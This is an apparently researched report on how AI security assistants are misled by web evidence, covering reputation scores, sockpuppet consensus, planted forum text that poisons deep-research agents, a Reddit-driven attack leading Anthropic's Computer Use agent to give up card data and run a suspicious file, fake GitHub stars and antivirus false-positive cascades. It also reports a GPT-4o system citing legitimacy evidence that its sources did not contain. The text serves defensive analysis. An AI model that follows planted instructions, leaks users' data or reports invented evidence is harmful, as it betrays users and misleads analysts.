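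A file hash is much more precise. It is computed from the file's contents, so changing a single byte produces a different hash. Gridinsoft's *The svchost exe (Host Process for Windows Services) Microsoft Corporation File Malware* covers one exact copy of the program and rates it clean. If a file on the laptop in the accounts department has the same hash, it is the same file, so the verdict applies to it.

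An attacker can make a trivial change to malware and get a hash that nobody has seen before. A lookup of that hash then returns nothing, or only what the attacker has published about it.

| What the investigator looks up | What a matching page describes | How an attacker can exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| File name | Some program with that name | Give malware the name of a well-known program |
| File hash | A file with identical contents | Alter the malware, then publish a page about the new hash |
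| Domain | The website when someone last checked it | Take over a domain with a good record, or start using a domain after the check |

A hash match with a file that a trusted company has published is strong evidence of safety. Finding no search results for a hash is almost no evidence, and a single page by an unknown author calling the hash safe is only slightly stronger.

Professional services also look at where a file came from. ReversingLabs gives its best grade to files that come from companies such as Microsoft and IBM or carry their certificates. It grades files from the download site SourceForge two levels lower but still counts them as clean, even though outside developers upload the software there.

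### Guides to removing malware

A search for a suspicious file can also bring up instructions for removing it. PCrisk's *How to avoid svchost.exe infection* explains that criminals disguise malware as legitimate Windows processes. It advises readers to remove the process as soon as possible if they have any reason to think it isn't part of Windows.

Some websites offer fake advice on removing malware to distribute fake antivirus software, which is itself malware. *It Never Rains but It Pours* (Koide, Chiba and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that collected 2,913 of these sites. The sites crowd the search results for particular threats, so people with a real infection struggle to find correct advice.

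These publishers profit from alarm, so their pages are more likely to make an assistant suspect a harmless file than clear a malicious one.

### How a website earns a trust score

Other services rate whole websites, usually with a score out of 100. One of the best known is ScamAdviser. Its head, Jorij Abraham, said in Trend Micro's *12 Questions for* (2022) that the score uses more than 40 data sources, including the web server's address, the site's age, its contact details and its ratings on review sites.

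Gridinsoft can cap a site's score because of malware detections, and can raise it for verified contacts and many credible reviews. Its report on the domain scam.com lists four positive signals: no major detections, a 31.8-year history, a valid security certificate and a place in public traffic rankings. The only negative is poor reviews. An attacker's new domain could have no detections and a valid certificate on its first day, since nobody has detected it yet and some providers issue certificates free and automatically. A certificate lets a browser encrypt its connection to the site, but it doesn't show that the owner is honest.

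A website's age is harder to fake, but an attacker can buy an expired domain or break into an old website, as the ranking fraudsters did.

The scores are weighted averages, more or less, and a small site named Tested.gg, which rates trading websites, publishes enough detail to show how one works. According to Tested.gg's *Trust Scores* and Tested.gg's *How reviews affect Trust Scores*, the weights are

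$$T = 0.40R + 0.15D + 0.45S$$

where $R$ is the score for user reviews, $D$ is the score for transparency, and $S$ stands for security practices and traffic together. A site gets 25 transparency points for a company name, 25 for an address, 20 for a registration number, 15 for a contact email and 15 for a domain more than two years old. If nobody checked the details, the owner of a new domain could copy a real company's and get 85 of the 100 points. With perfect fake reviews as well, the site would have 0.40 × 100 + 0.15 × 85 = 52.75 points before anyone looked at its security or traffic. Newer reviews also count for more, which would help someone who buys a batch of fake ones.

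Reputation sites sometimes repeat one another. Gridinsoft's *Scamdetector.com Website Review* (2025) cites a high score from ScamAdviser, which it describes as an independent source. On another page, Gridinsoft displays a ScamAdviser-based score of 100% and notes that the score doesn't affect Gridinsoft's own rating. An assistant that found pages from both Gridinsoft and ScamAdviser could easily count ScamAdviser's opinion twice, much like the mistake Gemini 3 Flash made in Chen and colleagues' test.

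The sites also differ on basic facts. Gridinsoft's *Scamadviser.com Website Review* (2026) puts the age of ScamAdviser's own domain at 14 years, while ScanMalware's *Security Scan Report* (2026) puts it at 28. One of them may be wrong, or the domain may have lapsed before its current owner registered it.

ScanMalware's AI verdict on ScamAdviser was "Safe Website", with 92% confidence. The listed reasons were that the site shows its own brand, has no login or payment forms and lacks malicious indicators. A server that sends commands to malware could easily host a small website with its own logo and no forms.

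An attacker can also put fake signs of trustworthiness on their own site. *ScamWorld* (2026), a test environment for AI agents that browse the web, includes 330 of these signs on 80 websites. In one episode, an investment site promised an 8000% return after 450 days and displayed a made-up endorsement from Elon Musk. The site deceived an agent that the researchers had asked to activate a plan there.

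### How accurate the scores are

The best measurement comes from *LOKI* (2025), which describes a system that finds scam websites through search engines. The researchers looked up the ScamAdviser scores of the 52,493 sites that the system's classifier labelled as scams. About 62% scored below 85, the threshold that earlier researchers had used to select harmless sites, so the other 38%, or about 20,000 sites, would have counted as harmless. Only 25% scored below 60, the range in which ScamAdviser advises caution or worse.

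The classifier must have mislabelled some of these sites, since nobody checked all 52,493 by hand. In the researchers' tests, though, 98% of the sites it called scams were scams. Even if it did much worse on new sites, its mistakes would probably not account for all 20,000.

*LOKI* also covers Trustpilot, a customer review site that earns money by selling services to the businesses reviewed there. About 10.6% of the scam sites (5,540) had a Trustpilot rating. Of these, 61% were rated "Poor" and 12% "Excellent". Trustpilot had flagged 52 of the sites for breaching its guidelines, which suggests fake reviews or similar tricks. The researchers suspect that fake reviews also produced some of the "Excellent" ratings, although others may belong to honest businesses that the classifier mislabeled as scams. They warn that scores from both services lag behind new scams and that scammers can manipulate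 them.

*Paid to Look Like Truth* (2026), a study of advertisements disguised as news, gives more favourable evidence. It combined data from 19 website-checking services and found that scam checkers such as ScamAdviser provided the most useful signals for detecting misleading sites. This is compatible with the *LOKI* results, because a score that is wrong about a third of scams can still improve a classifier that has many other signals. An assistant that reads only one score has no other signals to offset its errors.

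Two people who judged websites for *ReDence* (2026), a study of scam detection, found VirusTotal and ScamAdviser of limited use and still had to examine each site and check its claims elsewhere. They got more help from a tool that found conflicting phone numbers on a site's pages and looked up the other domains named in its security certificate. A certificate may be more useful for tracing a site's connections than as evidence that the site is safe.

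Rating services can also score genuine websites too low. In *Is Legit?*, a thread on the forum of the computer maker Purism, a user reports that the service Scam Detector gave their employer's genuine website 8 out of 100. This is one person's account, but a small company could lose business if an assistant believed such a score. Gridinsoft lets site owners request reconsideration for free.

Even posts that recommend rating sites can be advertising. *Top ScamAdviser Alternative Options for Secure Browsing*, a post on the Linux Foundation's forum, recommends a service called ScamAlerts in promotional language.

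### What a clean lookup proves

Professional analysts rely on similar evidence. In Liu and colleagues' study, 10,266 customer requests cited clean lookups. Some of these customers treated zero detections as proof of safety, and one wrote that a web address "has come back clean with 0/90 hits". Others dismissed one to three detections as probable mistakes.

The vendor's reviewers upheld 10,128 of these requests, or 98.7%, compared with 98.0% of all requests. Citing a clean lookup made little difference. An analyst who trusts clean lookups will nearly always be right, because nearly all the requests are justified, but trusting the lookups won't help the analyst spot an attacker's domain.

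Liu and colleagues also describe users who thought a domain was safe because its website was empty or redirected to Google. Attackers commonly use both tricks to hide malicious content from scanners.

New domains often have no detections because nobody has yet seen them do anything malicious. *BadDomains* describes a system that tries to recognise phishing domains at registration. Between 10 April and 28 July 2025 it correctly identified 59. It caught 47 of them before CERT.PL, Poland's national cyber incident team, learned of them from its other monitoring systems or an incident report. A check of those other systems on the day BadDomains raised its alert would have found nothing for most of the 59 domains.

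Bayes' rule shows how little reassurance a clean result gives in such a case. If $p$ is the probability that a domain is malicious before the lookup, the probability after a lookup with no detections is

$$P(\text{malicious} \mid 0) = \frac{p\,m}{p\,m + (1-p)\,h}$$

where $m$ is the share of malicious domains with no detections and $h$ is the share of harmless domains with none. Suppose the analyst starts at 50% and every harmless domain comes back clean, so $h = 1$. For malicious domains that have been active for months, $m$ might be 0.05, and a clean result would lower the probability to about 5%. For new domains, taking $m$ as 47/59, or about 0.80, lowers it only to 44%. The Polish figure covers phishing domains and CERT.PL's own monitors rather than VirusTotal, so this is a rough illustration.

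An assistant that treats the two clean results alike will be far too confident that the new domain is safe. It needs the domain's age to interpret the result, and should get the age from registration records because reputation pages can disagree about it.

### Evidence that no page contained

A model can also report a clean result that doesn't exist. Liu and colleagues' IOBHunter, running on GPT-4o, reported trustworthy evidence of legitimacy for 6,571 domains, and the researchers judged 182 of these findings wrong. In 15 of the 182, the model cited favorable descriptions of the domain from sources such as ScamAdviser, but when the researchers opened the sources, the descriptions weren't there. They attribute the errors mainly to hallucination, in which a language model invents information.

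Fifteen errors in 6,571 findings is a low rate, about 0.2%. But these errors are hard to spot because ScamAdviser is a real service that people use to check websites. An analyst who checked only whether the cited source was reputable would have accepted the claim. To catch the error, they would have had to open the page and look for the evidence.

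## Sockpuppet posts and false consensus

An analyst who finds one page calling a domain harmless will usually want a second opinion, and an attacker can fake that too. A sockpuppet is an account that someone uses to pose as an independent person. Someone who controls a few of them can ask a question on a forum, answer it from another account and agree with the answer from a third. If Jia and colleagues' fake post about the update server had come with a thread in which three users claimed to remember the same browser extension, four people would have seemed to vouch for the laptop's domain, even though one person had written all the posts.

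### Why agreement persuades

Agreement is good evidence when people reach it independently, because strangers rarely invent the same story. Language models respond to agreement, but they are bad at checking whether the people who agree are connected.

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested whether repeating a false report makes a model more likely to believe it. Models read false reports about invented people and judged whether the claim in them was true. Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the false claims after one report and 71% after three copies of it. For phi4, the rate rose from 21% to 90%. When the models could also answer "unsure", phi4's "true" answers still rose from 33% to 96%.

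Copies of the same report misled Gemini Pro less often. When it could answer "unsure", it accepted 11% of the lies after one report, 59% after three copies of that report, and all of them after three reports in different words. Gemini Flash accepted 93% of the lies after a single report, so an attacker targeting it would rarely need sockpuppets.

Plain copies had no effect on Gemini 3 Flash in Chen and colleagues' test, so the two studies differ on how much such copies help. In both, varied versions worked better than identical ones.

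In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), models followed a false claim far more often when the prompt credited it to an expert, a reference work or several independent sources than when the user merely believed it. They were especially likely to follow a claim presented as the official result of a lookup tool. A security assistant receives forum posts through a search tool, which may give a stranger's comment some authority.

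### Sites where anyone can post

Forums, question sites and code hosts suit this attack because they let anyone post and already rank well in search results. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Google agreed in February 2024 to pay Reddit, a large collection of discussion forums, $60 million a year for access to its content. OpenAI made a similar deal a few months later for an estimated $70 million a year. Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) reports that Reddit is one of the sources chatbots cite most often, according to both its executives and outside studies.

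404 Media, a technology news site, reports that Reddit users have seen posts there rank highly on Google within minutes of publication, and that companies buy accounts to exploit this.

Readers also expect less evidence from a forum post than from a threat report. A fake report needs certificates and packet records to look professional, but a commenter can simply write that a domain "is just the updater".

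In 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, a moderator of r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and experimental drugs, describes what looks like a staged conversation. A user posted screenshots from an app that tracks peptide doses and asked for advice about their cholesterol. Once the thread had attracted comments, the user added a link to the app, saying people kept asking about it. The moderator believes the app's creators wrote the post and used bots to produce sequences of comments, but the article doesn't report independent confirmation.

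Reddit posts may reach fewer assistants in future. In November 2026, Blaze Media's *Reddit locks down as bots eat the internet. Can online anonymity survive?* reported that Reddit plans to require a login for most of its site, partly to stop unauthorised copying by AI companies. If the plan survives testing, assistants that fetch pages without an agreement could lose access, though those from companies with licences presumably wouldn't.

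### Thirteen words in a forum thread

In the most detailed study of this manipulation, *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) of Cornell Tech examined STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, three open-source agents that run many searches and write a report with citations. All three searched Google through the same service and used GPT-4o-mini to write. The researchers gave them 176 questions in 11 topic groups, such as cancelling a subscription, choosing a restaurant or finding the best antivirus software.

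User-generated pages made up 16.7% of the addresses that Co-STORM retrieved, 18.7% for STORM and 23.4% for OmniThink. Reddit supplied more than half of these pages for every agent. The researchers picked topics on which people value community advice, so the shares would probably be lower for a random set of questions. They could see only citations for commercial products. User-generated pages accounted for 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations and 0.4% of those from OpenAI Deep Research, which cited three such pages in 176 reports.

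An attacker can't predict an agent's searches, but may be able to predict which pages they return. Zhang and colleagues measure this with a page's recurrence,

$$\rho(u) = \frac{\text{questions in the group for which the agent retrieves page } u}{\text{all questions in the group}}$$

OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video comparing two vacuum cleaners for all 11 questions about them, giving the video a recurrence of 1. Every agent repeatedly retrieved at least one user-generated page in 10 or more of the 11 groups.

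The researchers then tested what would happen if someone added a comment to such a page. They considered it unethical to post on the live web, so they used software to intercept search results before the agent read them. The software added about 13 words to the short extract from a chosen page, but only if the search returned that page. The words recommended something that doesn't exist, such as an invented Mexican restaurant near Austin.

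The agent's report can name the invented product only if the search returns an altered page, so

$$P(\text{named}) = P(\text{returned}) \times P(\text{named} \mid \text{returned})$$

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One altered page** | | | |
| Search returned it | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Report named the product, if returned | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |
| Report named the product, all runs | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
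| **Three altered pages** | | | |
| Search returned at least one | 66.1% | 87.5% | 78.7% |
| Report named the product, if returned | 61.9% | 52.4% | 41.7% |
| Report named the product, all runs | 40.9% | 45.8% | 32.8% |

The paper's abstract gives 38% to 51% as a share of the generated reports, but according to the results, that range applies only to runs in which the search returned the altered page. Over all runs the range is 22% to 37%, which is still a large effect for one sentence.

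Altering three pages worked better than altering one, succeeding up to 62% of the time when the search returned at least one of the three. For STORM and OmniThink, though, most of the gain came from the search finding an altered page more often, and a smaller part came from extra persuasion. The experiment added promotional text to several pages but didn't invent separate people who agreed, so a staged consensus could probably have a larger effect.

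Planted text can influence an agent's report even when the agent reads complete Reddit threads instead of short extracts. The researchers added about 130 words to the end of complete threads, at most 3.9% of the text the agent retrieved. The reports still named the product in 30% to 53% of the runs in which it appeared.

Zhang and colleagues' antivirus questions are the closest to security work. Co-STORM named the invented antivirus product in 50% of runs where the search returned the altered page, STORM in 60% and OmniThink in 20%. There were only 11 antivirus questions, so each percentage comes from a small number of runs. The systems named an invented cryptocurrency less often, at 0% to 30%, and the researchers suspect that models are more sceptical of an unknown coin than of an unknown roadside assistance firm.

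This attack works on subjects that people already discuss, where a new page would struggle to rank. An attacker promoting a fake security tool could comment on an old thread that agents already read. A newly registered domain has no old threads about it, so the attacker would have to start one, and the study doesn't measure how well that works. The study also used a small model from 2024, and newer models may be harder to fool.

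### From a Reddit post to a scam site

For *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), mostly at Columbia University, posted on the live web about an obscure invented product. They created a website for an "AI-Enhanced German Refrigerator", with specifications and a privacy notice. They promoted it in Reddit posts and set up a dedicated Reddit forum called "AI Fridge". They then tested Anthropic's Computer Use, an agent that operates a computer on the user's behalf and in this test held the user's address and card number.

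The agent went to the site and gave up the private data in all 10 trials that started from one of the Reddit posts, but in none of the 10 trials in which the researchers gave it the site's address directly. In a similar test with a supposed VPN program, the agent downloaded and ran a file from a site designed to look suspicious in all 10 trials.

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to agents' trust in established platforms. That may be right, but the Reddit post contained an instruction to visit the site along with the link, and the direct test apparently left the instruction out. Putting the same post on an unknown blog would have separated the effect of Reddit from the effect of the instruction. Because the post tells the agent what to do, the attack is partly a prompt injection, which newer models mostly resist. The researchers also found that plain posts telling the agent where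 to go worked better than elaborate ones with pictures.

### Accounts, answers and stars that build trust

Criminals have already used fake reputations on developers' sites. The report in which Netcraft tested login addresses also describes a fake programming interface for Solana, a cryptocurrency network. Any program that used it sent payments to the attacker's wallet. The attacker promoted it through blog tutorials, forum questions and answers, and dozens of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Several GitHub accounts shared a trading bot that contained the interface. These accounts had biographies, photographs, linked social media profiles and a believable coding history.

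Netcraft found at least five people who had copied the malicious code into their own public projects, some of which showed signs of AI coding tools. The company concludes that the attacker designed the accounts to get into AI training data. That motive is a guess, since the same accounts would also fool a human programmer. The victims' projects made the interface look more widely used, and no check for sockpuppets would have flagged them because the victims were real people with no connection to the attacker.

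A much cruder campaign appeared in May 2024. Sonatype's *PyPI Crypto-Stealer Targets Windows Users, Revives Malware Campaign* (2024) describes pytoileur, a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software. It could steal browser data and cryptocurrency. A two-day-old account on Stack Overflow, a question site for programmers, replied to people with unrelated problems by recommending that they install it. Sonatype, which sells protection against such packages, counted 264 downloads before it alerted PyPI's administrators. Some of these may have come from automated scanners, so the number of victims is unknown.

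The people asking for help could see that the answer was unrelated to their question, but an assistant searching for the package's name might see only an extract in which someone on Stack Overflow recommends it.

Attackers can also fake popularity without writing anything. Developers commonly treat the number of stars users have given a GitHub project as a sign of quality. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched records from July 2019 to December 2024 for signs of fraud. In one malicious project that posed as a blockchain application and stole cryptocurrency, at least 109 of the 111 stars looked fake.

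Their software looks for accounts that do almost nothing except star one project, and for groups of accounts that act together. It flags a group of at least 50 accounts and 10 projects if each project received stars from at least 25 of the accounts within 30 days. The researchers then kept only projects in which suspicious stars made up a large share of the total, because fake accounts also star popular projects to look normal. This left 18,617 projects and about 301,000 accounts. About one in six of the projects that gained 50 or more stars in July 2024 had run such a campaign.

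By January 2025, 90% of the 18,617 projects had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% in a random sample. Many of the missing projects had names suggesting pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and the researchers infer that most were malware. The study also found that buying stars attracts a little real interest for less than two months and then hurts the project. The later harm should deter a start-up, but it probably matters less to these projects, because 84% of them were active for less than ten days.

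### Majority voting when three of five results are copies

An obvious defence is to let the search results vote. Suppose a search for the laptop's domain returns five pages.

| Result | Verdict | Origin of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Blog of an unknown security firm | Harmless | The attacker |
| Answer on a question site | Harmless | The attacker's blog post, reworded |
| Forum comment | Harmless | The attacker's blog post, reworded |
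| Threat report | Malicious | A researcher's analysis |
| Another company's administrator | Malicious | The administrator's own incident |

"Harmless" wins by three votes to two. If the assistant counts origins instead of pages, "malicious" wins by two to one.

Voting looks attractive because it works so well for independent sources. If each of five is right 80% of the time, the majority is right with probability

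$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}(0.8)^k(0.2)^{5-k} \approx 0.94$$

When three of the five copy one source, they always agree and form the majority, regardless of the other two. The majority is then right only as often as the copied source, which is 80% of the time if its author is honest and 0% if its author is an attacker who lies.

Counting origins in the same example leaves three votes, one of which is always wrong. The assistant gets the right answer only if both honest sources are right, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. That is much better than 0%, but still not safe. An attacker could also invent a second, unrelated story and tie the vote. In a data void, the two honest pages wouldn't exist.

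*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) also distinguishes the number of reports from the number of underlying sources. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many. In the paper's simulation, a method that treats reports as independent gets rapidly worse as reports from one source multiply. According to the paper, the simulation builds in the dependence between reports, so it doesn't show that real agents behave the same way.

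Asking several models to vote doesn't solve the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten models acting as judges. The standard formula for the number of independent votes that $n$ correlated ones are worth, with average correlation $r$, gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r} = \frac{10}{1+9\times 0.21} \approx 3.5$$

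The correlation was stronger among the most accurate models, including models from different companies. If all ten models had read the same planted pages, the correlation would presumably be higher. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) studied agents that read from a shared feed. They accepted a false rumour more than half the time, even when a majority vote decided. Using a separate judge with access to the original material did not bring the rate below half either.

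### What moderators and duplicate detection catch

Moderation works best against high-volume manipulation. MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026) reports that Reddit removes nearly 2 million fake votes a day and has cut users' exposure to spam by 20%. He and colleagues tested their detector on a known malware campaign on GitHub, and it found 81% of the campaign's projects and 76% of its accounts. They warn that the patterns it detects aren't enough to justify punishing anyone, because some of the accounts may belong to real users.

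A single plausible comment is much harder to catch. Tingwei Zhang of the Cornell team told 404 Media that a moderator can't ban restaurant recommendations just because one might mislead a model. A false claim about a domain looks even less like spam, since it doesn't promote a product. Volunteers can also miss much larger falsehoods. Zhang and colleagues cite an editor whose hundreds of fake articles about Russian history on Chinese Wikipedia went undiscovered for over a decade.

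Some moderators have therefore restricted whole subjects. According to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, r/biohackers banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy because companies were using the forum to influence AI answers. Help Net Security's *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them* (2026) reports that r/opensource now requires a project to be at least a year old and have roughly three contributors, and the person posting to have a year-old account with a substantial history. These rules would block a two-day-old account like the one that promoted pytoileur, but they also block many honest programmers. One user complained that the rules exclude a package they have maintained alone for nine years.

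Software that looks for odd writing doesn't help much in finding planted text. The Cornell researchers used three detectors, which measure how predictable a text is, to compare 300 altered extracts with 300 genuine ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the detectors scored between 0.62 and 0.68. The planted text was also more fluent than what real users wrote, so the usual filter for garbled text would have removed the real users' writing instead.

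Removing all user-generated pages blocks attacks made through those sites. In the researchers' test with Co-STORM, this lowered the average quality score only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They argue that the score barely reflects the loss of first-hand experience, which seems likely. A security assistant could lose, for example, a thread in which real administrators identify a harmless domain that no company has documented.

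Duplicate detection is better at finding identical text than the same claim in new words. Comparing posts by meaning can catch some rewording, but it may also merge separate posts by two administrators who saw the same malware and described it in similar terms. Merging does no harm when several news sites rewrite one vendor's report, because those articles are a single piece of evidence.

Finding the duplicates doesn't show whether the original claim is true. In the test sets for *EchoSpec* (2026), a classifier that compared word use could barely separate reworded copies of false claims from reworded copies of true ones. It scored 0.60 to 0.68 on the same scale as the Cornell detectors.

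The account behind a post is sometimes better evidence of deception than the text. Sonatype's researcher told The Hacker News (2024) that the Stack Overflow and PyPI accounts behind pytoileur were probably linked, because both were new and neither had done anything except publish or promote the package. An assistant could make the same check if its search tool returned account histories, which ordinary search extracts don't include. The check would miss the accounts in Netcraft's case, which had credible histories. It would also miss many of the accounts that star projects in groups, which He and colleagues found stay active for about as long as ordinary users.

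## Virus hoaxes, planted detections and withdrawn reports

People and companies passed on false security claims long before language models could read them, and most did so in good faith. Some of the older cases are documented well enough to trace a claim back to the file or conversation that started it.

### Two harmless Windows files

In the spring of 2001, an e-mail warned Windows users about a virus in a file called SULFNBK.EXE. Bekker (2001) reported in *Hoax Serves as Reminder to Users* that, according to the e-mail, the virus would delete every file on the hard drive on 1 June and antivirus software could not detect it. The e-mail told people to search for the file and delete it. No such virus existed. SULFNBK.EXE was a utility in Windows 95 and 98 that backed up and restored long file names.

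The e-mail was convincing because it told people to search for the file. Many found it, but Microsoft had put it there, so it would have been there whether or not they had a virus. In *Re: FW: VIRUS ALERT* (2002), an exchange on an academic mailing list about a similar hoax, one member told colleagues that she had checked her hard drive, found the virus and no doubt passed it on. The clean VirusTotal score in Jia and colleagues' fake post works the same way.

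The hoax apparently began as an honest mistake. According to Kaspersky's *Virus Hoax Coaxes Users to Delete Files* (2001), the file that experts at the website SecurityPortal obtained from the user who sent the first warning was infected with a real virus, Magistr. The warning was accurate only for that user's computer.

Symantec, an antivirus company, refuted the hoax e-mail early. It dated the first report, in Portuguese from Brazil, to 17 April 2001. *SERIOUS (no, it isn't)* (2001) quotes a mailing list where someone forwarded the warning and another member found Symantec's notice by searching Google for the file name. The search worked because a company that people trusted had already written about the file.

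The e-mail kept circulating anyway. Nuketown's *sulfnbk.exe is not a virus* reproduces a copy from January 2002, more than seven months after the virus was supposed to strike. In that copy, the virus sleeps for 14 days and then wipes the hard drive, so the warning no longer had a fixed date that would expose it as false.

In 2002 a second hoax followed the same pattern with jdbgmgr.exe, a Microsoft tool for Java programmers. The e-mail also accurately mentioned the file's teddy bear icon. In *New Virus Hoax Terrorizes Users* (2002), dated 1 May, Kaspersky reported calls from many countries and again blamed someone who had found Magistr in the file. Leyden (2002), in *Hoax virus alert could cripple Windows Java*, was more cautious and wrote that Magistr seemed to have prompted the warning. The hoax was still spreading two weeks after Kaspersky's notice. Sophos had received thousands of inquiries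 in a week, according to Bekker (2002) in *Hoax Circulating About Java File*, and Microsoft had published repair instructions for people who had deleted the file.

Deleting jdbgmgr.exe probably did little damage. In its *FAQ from Security Newsgroups*, Microsoft told people who had removed the file that they needn't restore it, since they were unlikely ever to need it.

Symantec's notice debunking the SULFNBK.EXE hoax reprinted the hoax e-mail, and Spector (2001) complained on a mailing list that someone might read to the end and follow the e-mail's instructions. A person would have to be careless to do that, but a retrieval system that splits the notice into chunks could do it routinely, because the e-mail might end up in a separate chunk from the sentence that calls it a hoax.

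### Clean files that 14 companies flagged

Antivirus companies have also trusted one another's verdicts too readily. In 2009 a German computer magazine created a clean file, asked Kaspersky to add a false detection for it, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners on the site flagged it.

Kaspersky repeated the experiment with more files, as its analyst Magnus Kalkuhl explained in *On the way to better testing*, a 2010 post on the company's Securelist blog. His team created 20 clean files, added fake detections for ten of them and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal over several days. After ten days, up to 14 other companies were flagging those ten files.

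The false verdicts could spread because VirusTotal passes a file to companies whose scanners may have missed it. A company that receives such a file should check it before adding a detection, but Kalkuhl argued that product tests discouraged this. Testers could examine only some of the hundreds of thousands of files in their collections, so they classified the rest by what most scanners reported. If most scanners flagged a clean file, a company that correctly left it alone would lose marks for missing malware.

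ESET, a competitor whose product had not copied the detections, criticised the experiment in WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and Unacceptable Shortcuts* (2010). "Up to 14" was a maximum, and several companies had flagged only one or two of the files. One company had marked all of them, but only as "suspicious" and only in its online scanner. Kalkuhl himself thought that aggressive heuristics, rules that flag files for looking unusual, had caused some of the detections. He also did not report the results for the other ten files, so readers cannot tell how many of the 14 companies would have flagged files without copying.

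The magazine's single file is harder to explain away, since more than 20 scanners eventually reported a detection that Kaspersky had invented on request. David Harley, ESET's malware intelligence director, soon co-wrote Securelist's *Cascading false positives* with Kalkuhl, in which they said they agreed on all major points.

Another Russian company, Dr.Web, ran a test without planting any fake detections. Its head, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that the company sent a testing laboratory slightly modified clean files and said clearly that they were harmless. Seven products flagged the files at once, and a week later half of the products did. This is Sharov's recollection of an unpublished experiment, but it suggests that a false detection can spread after an ordinary scanner error.

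The story of the Kaspersky experiment has changed in the retelling. KrebsOnSecurity credits the German magazine with the ten files, but Kalkuhl's post credits it with one file.

### The allegations against Kaspersky

In August 2015, Reuters reported that two anonymous former Kaspersky employees had accused the company of secretly tricking rivals, including Microsoft, AVG and Avast, into flagging clean files as malicious. They alleged that this went on for more than ten years, mostly between 2009 and 2013, and that Eugene Kaspersky, the company's co-founder, ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish smaller competitors he believed were copying his software.

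One reported way to plant a false detection was to take an important file found on many computers, insert malicious code and send the altered file anonymously to VirusTotal. A rival's software would then start flagging the altered file. If the detection rule was loose enough, the software would also flag the original and might remove it from customers' computers.

Kaspersky (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false". The company acknowledged only the experiment with 20 files, which it had made public, and said that unknown attackers had misled Kaspersky's products in 2012. KrebsOnSecurity reported that Sharov, a competitor, wasn't convinced that Kaspersky had deliberately attacked anyone.

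Someone has tricked antivirus software into quarantining legitimate files by planting altered versions of them. Dennis Batchelder, who ran Microsoft's antimalware research, told Reuters that in March 2013 many customers complained because the company's software had quarantined printer code. It took him about six hours to discover that the code closely resembled a file to which someone had added malicious code. His team later found thousands of altered files. AVG's former technology chief described waves of bad samples about four times a year for four years. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer incident. Antivirus companies met privately in Berlin in October 2013 to work out who was responsible, but according to Kaspersky they never found out.

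The accusation therefore remains unproven. The attacks are better documented. As with the planted pages, the attackers put bad evidence where automated software would collect it and base its results on it. Batchelder told his staff not to look for the culprit, because the weakness was that the industry's systems were based on trust.

Security executives told Reuters in 2015 that companies had become less willing to accept a competitor's verdict, but the problem hasn't disappeared. In *False Alarm Test September 2025* (2025), the Austrian testing laboratory AV-Comparatives complained that it increasingly sees "copycat" behaviour, in which vendors defend false alarms by pointing to other vendors' detections on a multi-scanner service. Its *Details of False Alarms* (2026), on the March 2026 test, repeats the complaint word for word. Neither report gives a figure for the copying, so the increase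 is the laboratory's impression.

The March results do show how misleading a count of detections can be. Of 20 products, 15 flagged a clean software package named Thinkgrinder.

| Products | Label |
|---|---|
| Bitdefender, Total Defense, VIPRE, G Data | Trojan.GenericKDZ.115473 |
| Avast, AVG, Norton | Win32:MalwareX-gen |
| F-Secure, TotalAV, Fortect | TR/W32.MalwareX |
| Trend Micro | Threat |
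| ESET | Suspicious |
| Quick Heal | Blocked |
| Sophos | Mal/Generic-S |
| McAfee | A code starting with "ti!" |

Identical labels suggest a shared detection engine, and AV-Comparatives notes that vendors license engines to one another. So the 15 wrong verdicts probably represent about eight separate judgments, or fewer if some of those were copied. An assistant that reads "15 of 20 engines" can't tell that the verdicts overlap unless it looks at the labels and knows which companies share technology.

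### A Yahoo login in Vermont

On 29 December 2016, the US government published "Grizzly Steppe", a report on Russian hacking that included a list of indicators. Burlington Electric, the city utility of Burlington, Vermont, loaded the indicators into its scanning system. The next day an employee checked a Yahoo e-mail account, and the computer connected to an IP address on the list. The utility's general manager, Neil Lunderville, recounts in *Hear the ‘Hacked’ Vermont Utility Manager In His Own Words* (Hackett, 2017) that the utility took the computer off the network and told federal authorities.

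That evening the Washington Post, citing unnamed officials, reported that Russian hackers had penetrated the US electricity grid through a utility in Vermont. Lunderville says the newspaper ran the story before confirming it with his company. Vermont's governor, Peter Shumlin, condemned "this sort of Russian meddling" in a statement quoted in Techdirt's *Washington Post Falsely Claims Russia Hacked Vermont Utility Because OMG Russians* (2017). News organisations in the United States and abroad repeated the Post's claim.

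The correction took about three days and arrived in pieces. Hackett (2017), in *What the Washington Post’s Hacked Electrical Grid Report Got Wrong*, gives the sequence:

- **Friday, 30 December.** Soon after the story appeared, the utility announced that it had "detected the malware" on one laptop, which was not connected to the grid's systems.
- **Saturday.** The Post added an editor's note withdrawing the claim about the grid.
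- **Sunday.** The utility explained that the supposed malware was a type of internet traffic that had also appeared elsewhere in the country.
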